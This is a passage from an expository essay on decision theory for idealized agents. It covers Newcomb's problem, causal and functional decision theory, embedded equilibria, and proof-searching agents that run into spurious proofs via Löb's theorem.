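The designer's bigger difficulty is computing the payoff. The roulette calculation assumed that the two guns' outcomes were independent. Suppose instead that everyone who would survive the first gun would also survive the second. Then the first gun is worth nothing, because it never spares a player whom the second would kill. The second is worth half of 6/7 − 5/6, or 1/84, so the player chooses the safer gun. Changing this assumption, which no trial could test, reverses the recommendation even though the payoffs and survival rates stay the same.

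A designer can rule this out by using only additive payoffs, which sum a separate term for each option's outcome and have no term that depends on a combination of outcomes. Koch and Imai proved earlier that these are the only counterfactual payoffs that can always be computed from a trial. The doctor's rule isn't additive, because it depends on whether the *same* patient would have lived without the drug. With three or more options, additive payoffs can lead to choices that no ordinary payoff would. With only two, such as treating and not treating, some ordinary payoff always ranks the policies in the same way, so the adviser could ignore what would have happened otherwise and still give the same advice.

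## Newcomb's problem and the choice of what to vary

The designer of the treatment adviser could easily tell which variable to set by hand, because the program chose only the treatment. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, makes this much harder. Box A contains $1,000, and box B is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take only box B or take both boxes. Earlier, a predictor called Omega examined the agent and predicted its choice. If Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, it put the $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise, it left the box empty. Omega has done this many times, and has predicted correctly for 99 percent of the agents who take only box B and 99 percent of those who take both.

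Salamon discussed this problem in the third post of her series, *Decision theory* (2009). She thought Pearl's causal models were perhaps the best formal method for computing a "would". But before you intervene on a variable, you have to pick the one that stands for the agent's decision, and she found at least three candidates.

One is the agent's action. Omega made its guess before the agent acted, so no arrow runs from the action to the contents of box B. If p is the chance that box B is full, then

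U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whether p is 0.01 or 0.99.

Another candidate is what Salamon calls the agent's *innards*, the physical circuitry between its sensors and its outputs. Omega scanned the circuitry, so arrows run from it both to the action and to Omega's guess. If we set the circuitry to a kind that takes one box, box B is full with a probability of 0.99, and if we set it to a kind that takes both, the probability is 0.01. This gives

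U(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

U(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

The last candidate is the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs. This output is abstract, not physical, just as 56 is the output of multiplying 7 by 8. Suppose Omega makes its guess by running the same algorithm, with occasional errors. Arrows then run from the output to both the action and the guess, and the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two. With these prizes, Omega only needs to be right more than 50.05 percent of the time for one box to be better under either of the last two methods.

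Each method makes the agent assume that, given what it knows, the chosen variable is unrelated to everything except its effects, because the designer cuts the arrows into that variable. An agent that varies its action must therefore treat the action as independent of Omega's guess, although the two have nearly always matched.

### A copy that never looks at you

To separate the agent's innards from its algorithm, Salamon used a prisoner's dilemma against Clippy, an imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips. Each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses payoffs for the same game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Clippy runs the same algorithm as the agent, but it has never scanned the agent,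 and the agent's circuitry doesn't affect it.

An agent that varies its innards therefore treats Clippy's behaviour as fixed. If Clippy cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the agent defects. An agent that varies its algorithm's output changes both players' moves. It gets 2 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if the output is "defect", so it cooperates.

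The match needn't be perfect for this agent to cooperate. If the opponent makes the same move as the agent 80 percent of the time, "cooperate" is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and "defect" is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The two values are equal at 75 percent, and below that even this agent should defect.

Clippy wants paperclips and the agent presumably doesn't, so their programs can't be identical. If we say that they run the same algorithm, we have to mean that they apply the same procedure for choosing to different goals. Someone has to judge that the difference in goals doesn't matter here.

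### A predictor that looks at a dot

In the discussion under Salamon's post, one commenter described an Omega that predicts an agent's choice from the color of a dot on the agent's forehead, without examining the agent's reasoning. So far, everyone with a red dot has had a brain defect that makes them answer "one box!" to every question, while everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain and has taken both boxes. Omega therefore fills box B for people with red dots and leaves it empty for people with blue ones.

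This Omega's record is at least as good as the original's, but an agent with a blue dot should take both boxes. Box B is empty, and leaving box A behind would not have filled it. The action is the right thing to vary here. Varying the algorithm's output gives the same answer if the designer has drawn the arrows correctly, because the output doesn't affect the dot. But a designer who saw the record and copied the arrows from the original problem would have an agent that took only box B, expecting $990,000, and got nothing. An agent that hadn't seen its own forehead and conditioned on its choice would make the same mistake, since everyone who took one box had a red dot.

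So the designer can't use Omega's record alone to decide which arrows to draw, just as no one could tell the two very different hospitals apart by their records of treatments and recoveries. The designer also has to know how Omega makes its guesses.

The answer is less clear for an agent that varies its innards because, as a reply to the commenter explained, it depends on when the imagined change takes place. Omega must have learned its rule about dots somehow, perhaps by watching people built like this agent. If the agent had been given different innards before Omega learned the rule, and Omega had watched it or copies of it take one box, Omega might have learned to fill the box for blue dots. An agent that imagines the change happening that early may therefore take one box, while an agent that imagines it happening this morning takes both. The same is true for an agent that varies its algorithm's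 output, if the people Omega studied were running the same algorithm. The designer may therefore need to specify some history as well as the variable.

### The case for taking both boxes

*Causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it causes, corresponds to varying the action. Many philosophers accept its advice to take both boxes, including Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends it in his essay *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He uses a version of the problem with transparent boxes. If box B contains a million dollars, you get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only box B. If box B is empty, you get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only box B. Either way, you get $1,000 more by taking both.

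The usual retort is that people who take one box end up richer. In the original problem, about 990 of every thousand agents who take only the closed box find a million dollars in it, compared with about ten of every thousand who take both. Schwarz accepts this, but denies that it shows who chose well. Agents do better by taking both boxes whether the closed box is full or empty. The one-boxers are richer because Omega gave them better boxes to choose from. He describes this as a situation where it pays to be irrational.

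Salamon's builder, though, decides what to install in Bob before Omega scans him, and Bob's design *causes* Omega's guess. So even a builder who is a causal decision theorist should want Bob to take one box. Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. A causal agent that is about to be copied, and will then play against its copy, would reprogram itself to cooperate, because both players would inherit the change and get 2 instead of 1. If the copying has already happened, the agent sees no reason to cooperate, even though its goals are the same, because changing itself wouldn't change the copy.

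Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which rule an engineer should install to get the highest payoff over an agent's lifetime. He doesn't think that the answer tells an agent standing in front of the boxes what to do, and he doubts that any one rule would always win. Someone might offer terrible options to every agent that uses a particular rule and excellent ones to everybody else. (In such a world, Salamon's assumption that only a machine's policy affects the world would be false.)

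He would rather change what the agent cares about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose Twinky cares about her clone's prison time as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is never worse and is sometimes better, so a causal agent that cares about its clone can stay silent without any new theory of "would".

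This agent would still take both of Omega's boxes. Schwarz isn't troubled by that because such situations "practically never" arise in worlds like ours. This reason is more convincing for people than for programs, which others can copy, read and run in advance. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict its moves with 90 percent accuracy. If it played the prisoner's dilemma against programmers who cooperated only when they predicted it would, cooperating would have an expected value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

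### The case for varying the algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a builder starts with a causal agent and lets it improve its own rule, the agent won't improve the rule enough. They use examples of two kinds of blackmail to show why.

In the first, a researcher has a copy of an agent's code and can use it to predict what the agent will do. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if the agent is going to pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would have refused to pay never receives the threat, so it loses nothing.

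Soares and Fallenstein propose that the agent compare *policies* instead of actions. Before considering its observations, the agent works out which policy would have the best results. "Refuse if there is a virus" leads to a loss of 0, while "pay if there is a virus" leads to a loss of $100 million, so the agent adopts the first policy and follows it whatever it sees. A causal agent would choose that policy too, if it could commit before the researcher got hold of its code.

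In the second kind of blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself, and uses that code to work out whether the agent will rewrite itself to refuse. In a causal model, the agent's decision has no effect on the code the researcher has, so the agent concludes that its decision won't change whether the threat comes. It therefore sees no benefit in committing to refuse, even if it compares whole policies. If it varied the output of the algorithm it shares with the researcher's copy, it would see that both would commit and that the researcher would then leave it alone.

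Yudkowsky proposed varying the algorithm's output and called this approach *timeless decision theory*. A later version is *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) sum up in the question "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* combines the same idea with comparing policies.

The argument for all three starts from the fact that several machines can run the same computation. If two working calculators multiply 7 by 8, it makes no sense to ask what would happen if one got 54 and the other still got 56. Likewise, an agent and a faithful simulation of it can't give different outputs, so a comparison that changes only one of them describes an impossible case. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this link *subjunctive dependence*. The outputs agree for logical reasons, without either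 causing the other.

This differs from ordinary conditioning, although both give $990,000 and $11,000 in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein show the difference with another blackmail case. An agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether there is a scandal, then asks the agent for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay.

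An agent that conditions on its own action reasons that if it pays, there can't be a scandal. It would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. Averaged over all cases, this agent loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, whereas one that refuses loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. An agent that varies its algorithm's output also refuses, because the output affects whether the researcher writes to the agent, but no arrow runs from the output to the scandal.

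An agent that refuses blackmail can still be threatened and ruined when the predictor is fallible. Schwarz imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. You are certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. Under functional decision theory you should refuse, because an agent that refuses is less likely to be threatened. Schwarz considers this insane, since the threat has already arrived and can no longer be avoided. He concedes that he can't prove his view from premises that the other side would accept. For a builder who can choose the policy in advance, refusing is better on average if it prevents enough threats to outweigh the occasional ruin.

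### Which machines run the same algorithm?

To use the algorithm's output as the choice node, a designer needs a diagram that includes it. An accurate description of the world lists atoms or transistors, and no item is labelled "algorithm". Soares and Fallenstein, who favour this approach, admit that they don't know how to get from such a description to the diagram. They ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose programmer had used another programming language or deliberately made the code hard to read. No general procedure can determine, for any two programs, whether they always give the same output for the same input.

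The action node has a milder form of this problem, because finding one machine's action is easier than finding every place in the world where a certain algorithm is running. An action is also the work of many transistors, and it isn't always clear where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, for instance when the agent runs on several machines. Reducing the action to a single variable may also leave out something important. If some decisions take more computation than others and the agent can overheat, the designer can't ignore the transistors.

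In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the stronger claim that there is often no fact about which calculation a device is performing. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. It is doing normal arithmetic if people there read the signs the opposite way, but something else if we read its display our way, and nothing inside the calculator determines which reading is right.

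A defender can reply that the designer doesn't need to decide whether the two algorithms are "the same", because both displays depend on the same sum. If 2 + 2 came to 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5, and an agent can use that link. This seems a good answer to the calculator example, but the designer must still know how each output depends on the shared calculation. That is easy for calculators and much harder for a half-accurate model of somebody's mind.

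MacAskill also objects that under functional decision theory, a tiny change in the world can change what an agent ought to do. For example, suppose the Omega that looks at dots starts to consider the agent's age, then a few facts about its wiring, then a rough sketch of its reasoning, until Omega is running a full simulation of the agent. If "running the same algorithm" is all or nothing, the value of taking one box must jump at some point along the way.

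The jump disappears if the dependence comes in degrees. Suppose Omega runs the agent's algorithm with probability s and otherwise looks at the dot. Taking one box adds s × $1,000,000 to the expected contents of box B and gives up $1,000, so it is worth doing if s is more than 0.001. The expected payoffs change smoothly with s, and the agent switches to one box when that choice has the higher payoff, as in any other decision. But this Omega does run the algorithm some of the time, and if it always used a rough sketch instead, someone would still have to decide what s is.

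A causal model can include hardware errors, since every variable may depend on random factors of its own. Several people who discussed Salamon's post worried about such errors, for example a cosmic ray that flips a bit and makes the agent do something other than what its algorithm implies. Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing the opposite of the algorithm's output. The output "cooperate" is then worth 1.99 to each copy, and "defect" is worth 1.01. One commenter thought this missed a deeper problem, because a flipped bit can change which algorithm the machine is running. The agent would then be uncertain which node in the diagram was its own.

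### What else would be different?

A designer who has found every copy of the algorithm must still specify how the rest of the diagram changes with its output. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of the opponent that matches the agent's move 80 percent of the time. The payoffs are easy to compute because the opponent's description mentions the agent. They want a method that works out how any program's behaviour changes with the algorithm's output, including a program that never refers to the agent and merely correlates with it, or one that relies on a poor model of the agent. Nobody had such a method when they wrote.

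Schwarz thinks the difficulty goes deeper. If the algorithm outputs "one box", then "the algorithm outputs 'two boxes'" is a mathematical falsehood, like "7 × 8 = 54". In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false assumption, and everything follows from a contradiction. It would follow that box B is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. To avoid this, the agent has to stop drawing some of the conclusions that its assumption implies, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no rule for which ones. This is Goodman's problem of which facts to keep, where the facts now include the truths of arithmetic. If the agent stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts it, its probabilities also no longer obey the usual laws.

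The choice of what to hold fixed can affect the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent takes one box from Omega and cooperates with its copies. If it imagines that taking both boxes would also mean no longer cooperating, it will count the loss of cooperation against taking both boxes, even though the two situations are unrelated.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, there would be a good chance that he wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So, following the theory, he has children and is miserable, while a man who used causal decision theory would have none and be happier. A commenter objected that if every father were certain to choose as his son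 does, the case would need an endless line of miserable ancestors and couldn't arise. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only a significant probability that the father chose the same way.

He suggests supposing something less drastic, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Such agents could exist even if this one isn't among them, so the supposition doesn't contradict mathematics. It looks close to Salamon's innards node. However, this supposition no longer guarantees cooperation with a separate machine that runs the same algorithm, because that machine could stay as it is while this one changes.

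The philosopher Kocurek offers a more general defence. He argues that functional decision theory has to deal with impossible suppositions only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for human beings. But he adds that the assumption may hold for artificial agents, so his defence is less useful to someone building one.

Other defenders treat much of the difficulty as ordinary estimation. A voter may not know how strongly her decision to vote is linked to the decisions of people who think as she does, but she can say that she should vote if the link is stronger than some threshold. This is partly fair, since a causal agent also has to estimate things it doesn't know. But data on how often two people make the same choice can't distinguish a shared way of reasoning from a shared dot on the forehead, and the two call for different decisions.

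### Putting the dependence into the definition

One of Salamon's commenters wanted to do without the abstract algorithm. When two plants are alike, he said, we compare them with each other and don't explain the likeness by an ideal plant that both copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats agents in a similar way, with no node for a shared algorithm in its diagram. Each agent has beliefs about whole *universes*, which are rules for how the agents and everything around them behave. The agent predicts its own actions along with everyone else's, so an action it is considering can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper defends this form of conditioning as the rational way to reason for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

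The definition of a Nash equilibrium rests on the assumption that if one player switched, the others would carry on as before. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this may be a bad assumption if the players resemble each other. They let the modeller state a different one. The modeller specifies a set of allowed universes and a probability distribution q over them, the *dependency distribution*, and all the agents know both. The agents' policies form an *embedded equilibrium* if

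1. the universe that those policies produce is one of the allowed ones, and
2. each agent's policy is the best one for it, given the predictions below.

Suppose an agent has seen the history h and is considering the action a. It predicts its next observation e with

p(e | h, a) = ν(e | h, a) if ν(h, a) > 0, and q(e | h, a) otherwise.

Here ν is the actual universe from the agent's point of view, so the agent uses the true probabilities if its policy sometimes leads to a after h. Otherwise those probabilities are undefined, and the agent uses q.

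Their example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between twins who both cooperate. Since neither defects, the actual universe doesn't determine what would happen if one did. To specify this, Meulemans and colleagues use a distribution in which both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, defection becomes rarer, but whenever one player defects, so does the other. With the payoffs used for Clippy, an agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

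The result depends on q. Let r be the probability, according to q, that the other player would still cooperate if this one defected. Defecting is worth 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if r is at most one half. It is an equilibrium for twins who must match, since r is 0, but not for players who choose independently and always cooperate, since r is 1. The payoffs and observed behaviour are the same in both cases. Meulemans and colleagues say that the restrictions may come from nature, as with genetic relatives, or from a designer, as when a program plays against itself. But the definition takes q as given, so a modeller can't use it to check whether she has chosen the right q.

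An agent can learn part of the answer from experience. In another example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. They don't know that they are identical, so each starts with a probability α that the other is its copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from a long list. With the same payoffs as before, an agent should cooperate once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be its copy.

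Suppose α is 0.2, so both agents start by defecting. Let m be the total probability of the policies on the list that would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that did the same. A copy was certain to match the agent's moves, but an independent opponent had only a chance m of doing so. The odds that the opponent is a copy are therefore α to (1 − α)m. If m has fallen to 0.2 after three rounds, the odds are 0.2 to 0.16, and both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if policies that defect forever have a total probability of 0.3, m never falls below 0.3. The odds then never exceed 0.2 to 0.24, so both agents defect in every round.

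So the starting value of α can determine whether the result is lasting cooperation or lasting defection. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should be high because simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. The description of a universe with two copies of one agent is about half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to expect copies before seeing any evidence, but it is little help in predicting how an only partly similar opponent would respond.

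An agent can even learn to cooperate from a false model. In a variation on the example, an agent believes it may be in a world that copies its moves, so that cooperating would *cause* the other player to cooperate. This belief is false, because the other player is a separate agent that chooses at the same time. The agent still ends up cooperating under the same condition on α, and nothing it observes contradicts its belief. An agent that does well in this game may therefore still have the wrong arrows in its model, and may do badly in a different game.

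If agents also have to learn what their actions are worth, mistaken beliefs can support almost any behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policies in any environment, some beliefs make those policies look best to the agents and still fit everything they observe. For instance, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be a catastrophe. Like the robot that always turned left, it never tries anything else and so never finds out that it is wrong. The definition of embedded equilibrium rules out private beliefs like these, because all the agents use the true probabilities where they exist and the same q everywhere else. But whoever supplies q then has to avoid such mistakes. Agents that can read each other's source code might be able to work out some of the dependence for themselves, by proving what would follow from each of their own outputs.

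## A program that proves theorems about its own action

In all of these approaches to Newcomb's problem, somebody must supply the link between the agent's choice and the rest of the world, by drawing arrows or choosing a distribution such as q. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts as cousin_it, described an agent that finds the link by proving theorems. His setting has two fixed programs, agent() and world(). The first returns an action, and the second calls agent() at one or more points and then returns a number, the payoff. Neither program uses randomness, and agent() can read the source code of both.

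In his version of Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both. The function world() calls agent() once to predict the choice and fills box B accordingly. It then calls agent() again to get the actual choice, and returns the money in the boxes that the agent takes. This Omega is never wrong, because it runs the agent's own code.

The agent works as follows:

1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length, and collect every theorem of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U".
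2. Find the theorem with the largest U.
3. Return the A from that theorem.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. Two theorems are easy to prove from the code of world() alone: "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000". So the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

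The designer of this agent did not have to pick a choice node. Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these ideas with Slepnev, shows this in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) by changing the predictor so that it calls agent2() instead of agent(). The new program always gives the same output as agent() but may look completely different. A designer who substituted 1 and then 2 for the calls to agent() in the code of world() would leave the prediction unchanged and conclude that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The proof-searching agent takes one box, provided it can prove that the two programs have the same output. Nesov recommends removing any explicit input for the agent's action from the description of the world, because people are tempted to treat that input as the only thing the agent controls.

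This only partly answers how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in someone else's code, because some programs that agree have no short proof that they do, and a few have no proof at all.

### Why the winning theorem is true

The "implies" in these theorems is *material implication*. "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Since the agent returns 1, "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 17" are both true. It may seem odd that an agent could choose well by comparing statements like these.

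The agent can rely on the theorem with the largest payoff because acting on it makes its premise true. If the agent returns 1 because it proved "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000", then world() must return 1,000,000. This requires only that the proof system be consistent. If world() returned some other number, the system could prove that too by tracing the program step by step, and would therefore prove that world() returns two different numbers.

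The same reasoning shows why the agent never finds a proof that taking both boxes yields a billion. If it did, it would take both boxes and receive $1,000, and the theorem would be false. Nor can it discover partway through the search that it won't take both boxes. From "agent() is not 2", one more step gives "agent() = 2 implies world() = U" for every U, however large, so the agent would take both boxes after all. (A proof that only just fits within the length limit might leave no room for that extra step.)

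We have just worked out that the agent takes one box, and the agent can read the same code. A commenter on Slepnev's post asked why it can't copy our reasoning and get into trouble. It can't because we assumed that the proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Tracing the agent's code would also establish its choice, but that proof has to describe the entire search, so it is longer than the search allows.

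An undecided agent still needs a rule for which facts to keep when it supposes an action. This agent keeps all of them, including the facts about its own code, and avoids a contradiction only because it doesn't have time to derive one.

However, the guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. Suppose the search finds that action 1 implies 5 and action 2 implies 1,000. The agent takes action 2 and receives 1,000. Benja Fallenstein pointed out in the same discussion that the argument doesn't show that the agent would have received 5 for action 1. Slepnev claimed only to have explained counterfactuals about oneself, and said that an agent that reasoned about a different agent this way would "fail miserably". He also agreed that the method is completely impractical because it enumerates proofs.

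### True statements that lead to a bad choice

To avoid enumerating proofs, a designer might replace the search with an estimator that gives each statement a probability. Fallenstein's example in that discussion shows what can go wrong. This time, world() returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The estimator gives 99 percent probability to each of these statements:

- agent() = 1 implies world() = 1
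- agent() = 2 implies world() = 5

The agent therefore takes action 2 and receives 5, with a regret of 995. This makes the second statement true. The first is also true, because its premise is false.

Fallenstein had once thought that one could judge an estimator by how much probability it gives to false statements. This estimator passes that test, but so does one that correctly gives 1,000 for action 1, since the agent would then take action 1 and both of that estimator's statements would be true. The test doesn't distinguish the two, although the first leads the agent to miss almost all of the available payoff. The robot at the T-junction also had a perfect record, but only because its log had no entries for the right arm. Here the designer can check a statement about every action and still find nothing wrong.

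Slepnev remarked that an estimator could evidently be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because a statement can be true without being provable. His own agent would do well in this world, since it would quickly prove that action 1 implies 1,000 and take action 1. "Action 1 implies 1" would then be false, so no proof of it could exist. Requiring proof removes this failure, but some ways of searching for proofs bring it back.

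### Taking $5 instead of $10

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and world() returns the value of the bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, give the agent a different search rule. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form

"agent() = 5 implies world() = x, and agent() = 10 implies world() = y",

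where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

The reason is *Löb's theorem*. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. A system can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one would expect a sound system to be able to prove it for every P.

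Löb's theorem applies only if the system *proves* the conditional; its truth alone isn't enough. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle in which careless use of the theorem seems to show that 2 = 1, on the grounds that nobody can prove that 2 = 1. "If 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1" is true of a consistent system, since the premise is false. But a consistent system can't prove this conditional, so the theorem doesn't apply.

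The theorem itself has a short proof. Assume that the system proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent, within the system, to "if S is provable, then P". Gödel showed how to build sentences that refer to their own provability.
2. Suppose S is provable. Then the system proves "if S is provable, then P". It can also check the proof of S, so it proves that S is provable. Combining these, it proves P.
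3. The system can carry out step 2 itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable". Together with the assumption, this gives "if S is provable, then P".
4. But that is S. So S is provable, and by step 2, P is provable.

For the two bills, let P be "agent() = 5 implies world() = 5, and agent() = 10 implies world() = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Since 5 is larger than 0, the agent finds a proof of the kind it is looking for and takes the $5.
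2. world() then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the premise of the second half is false, which makes the second half true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no mistake, and more thinking won't help the agent, because the statement that the $10 bill is worth nothing to it is both true and proved.

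### Which search rules are vulnerable

Slepnev's 2010 agent would take the $10. It collects all the theorems it can find, including that $5 implies 5 and $10 implies 10, and acts on the one with the largest payoff. To take the $5, it would need a theorem that the $5 leads to at least 10. Taking the $5 would then make that theorem false, so a consistent system can't prove it. This works if the limit on proof length is high enough to allow the proofs of those two theorems. The designer has to choose that limit and can't work it out from the code of world().

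The vulnerable rules commit the agent to a payoff for the $10 before it has seen the other theorems. In *UDT with Known Search Order* (UDT is updateless decision theory), Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when this harms one family of agents. For each action, the agent has a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one on the list that it can prove. It then takes the action with the largest stored payoff. The agent can prove facts about the order of its own search, which the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

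The stored payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. If the agent can prove a false payoff for an action, it can prove the true one as well, so it can prove that taking the action leads to a contradiction. It can therefore prove that it won't take the action. Every payoff for that action is then provable, and the agent stores the first one it tries.

If the agent is choosing between the $5 and $10 bills and breaks ties in favor of the $10, it takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5.

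| First payoff tried for the $10 | First payoff tried for the $5 | Stored for the $10 | Stored for the $5 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | $5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | $10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | $10 |

In the third row, the agent makes the right choice even though it has a spurious proof that the $5 is worthless.

Checking that a proof is valid doesn't protect an agent either. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev describes an agent that takes an action if someone gives it a valid proof that the action is best. By Löb's theorem, there is a valid proof that taking the $5 is best, so a malicious program can search for this proof and give it to the agent. Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem.

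A designer can also build a bad search by accident, for example by having the agent try short proofs first. This works in the simple version with two bills, where the ordinary proofs are very short and lead the agent to the $10. But if world() does a long calculation before it pays out the $10, the ordinary proof has to follow that calculation to the end. The spurious proof stays about as short as it was, because it shows only that the agent never takes the $10, so the agent may find it first. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the correct choice.

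### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a repair that became known as "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev set it out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011):

1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the system proves it implies.
3. Take the action with the largest payoff.

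If the system proves only true statements, the agent never uses the first step, since using it would make a theorem false. The step still rules out spurious proofs. Suppose the system could prove that taking the $10 implies 0. It can also prove that taking the $10 implies 10, so it could prove that the agent won't take the $10. Because of the first step, the agent would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. So there is no such spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10. By the same argument, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

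To apply the first step without a length limit, the agent has to know when a statement has no proof, but a program that searched for one would never finish if there were none. So Slepnev gave both programs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. With the oracle, the agent doesn't depend on an arbitrary limit, and Slepnev could say exactly what it achieves: if the system proves that some action is optimal, the agent takes it.

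If the system can't prove any payoff for one of the actions, the agent has no answer. This often happens in games between players with different programs or different payoffs. Slepnev wrote in the discussion that for games with different payoffs, he and Nesov had "no foothold at all". Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and he isn't sure that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule.

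The rule also depends on a prover that misses nothing. In an online discussion of the *Embedded Agency* material, Garrabrant imagined a prover that fails to prove "I take the $5" but does prove "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2". An agent that checks only for the first statement would not find it, and could use the second to complete the loop and take the $5.

Even with a perfect prover, an agent needs a way to identify spurious implications. One hope was to recognize them by their proofs, discarding "P implies Q" if the easiest way to prove it is to refute P. Slepnev objected that someone could rig the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case with a more fundamental problem. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent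 takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so implies 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

Nearly every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should pay 10. But suppose arithmetic proved that taking action 1 implies a payoff of 10, which means proving that if the agent takes action 1, arithmetic is consistent. The agent would then take action 1. Arithmetic would also prove that the agent takes action 1, and so would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. This argument can be carried out within arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

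Adding the chicken rule would change nothing here, because arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't take action 1. Such a proof would also amount to arithmetic proving its own consistency. The agent has a valid proof that action 1 implies 0 and no proof that it won't take action 1, yet the first proof still seems to give the wrong answer about what action 1 would do.

### Trying the best payoff first

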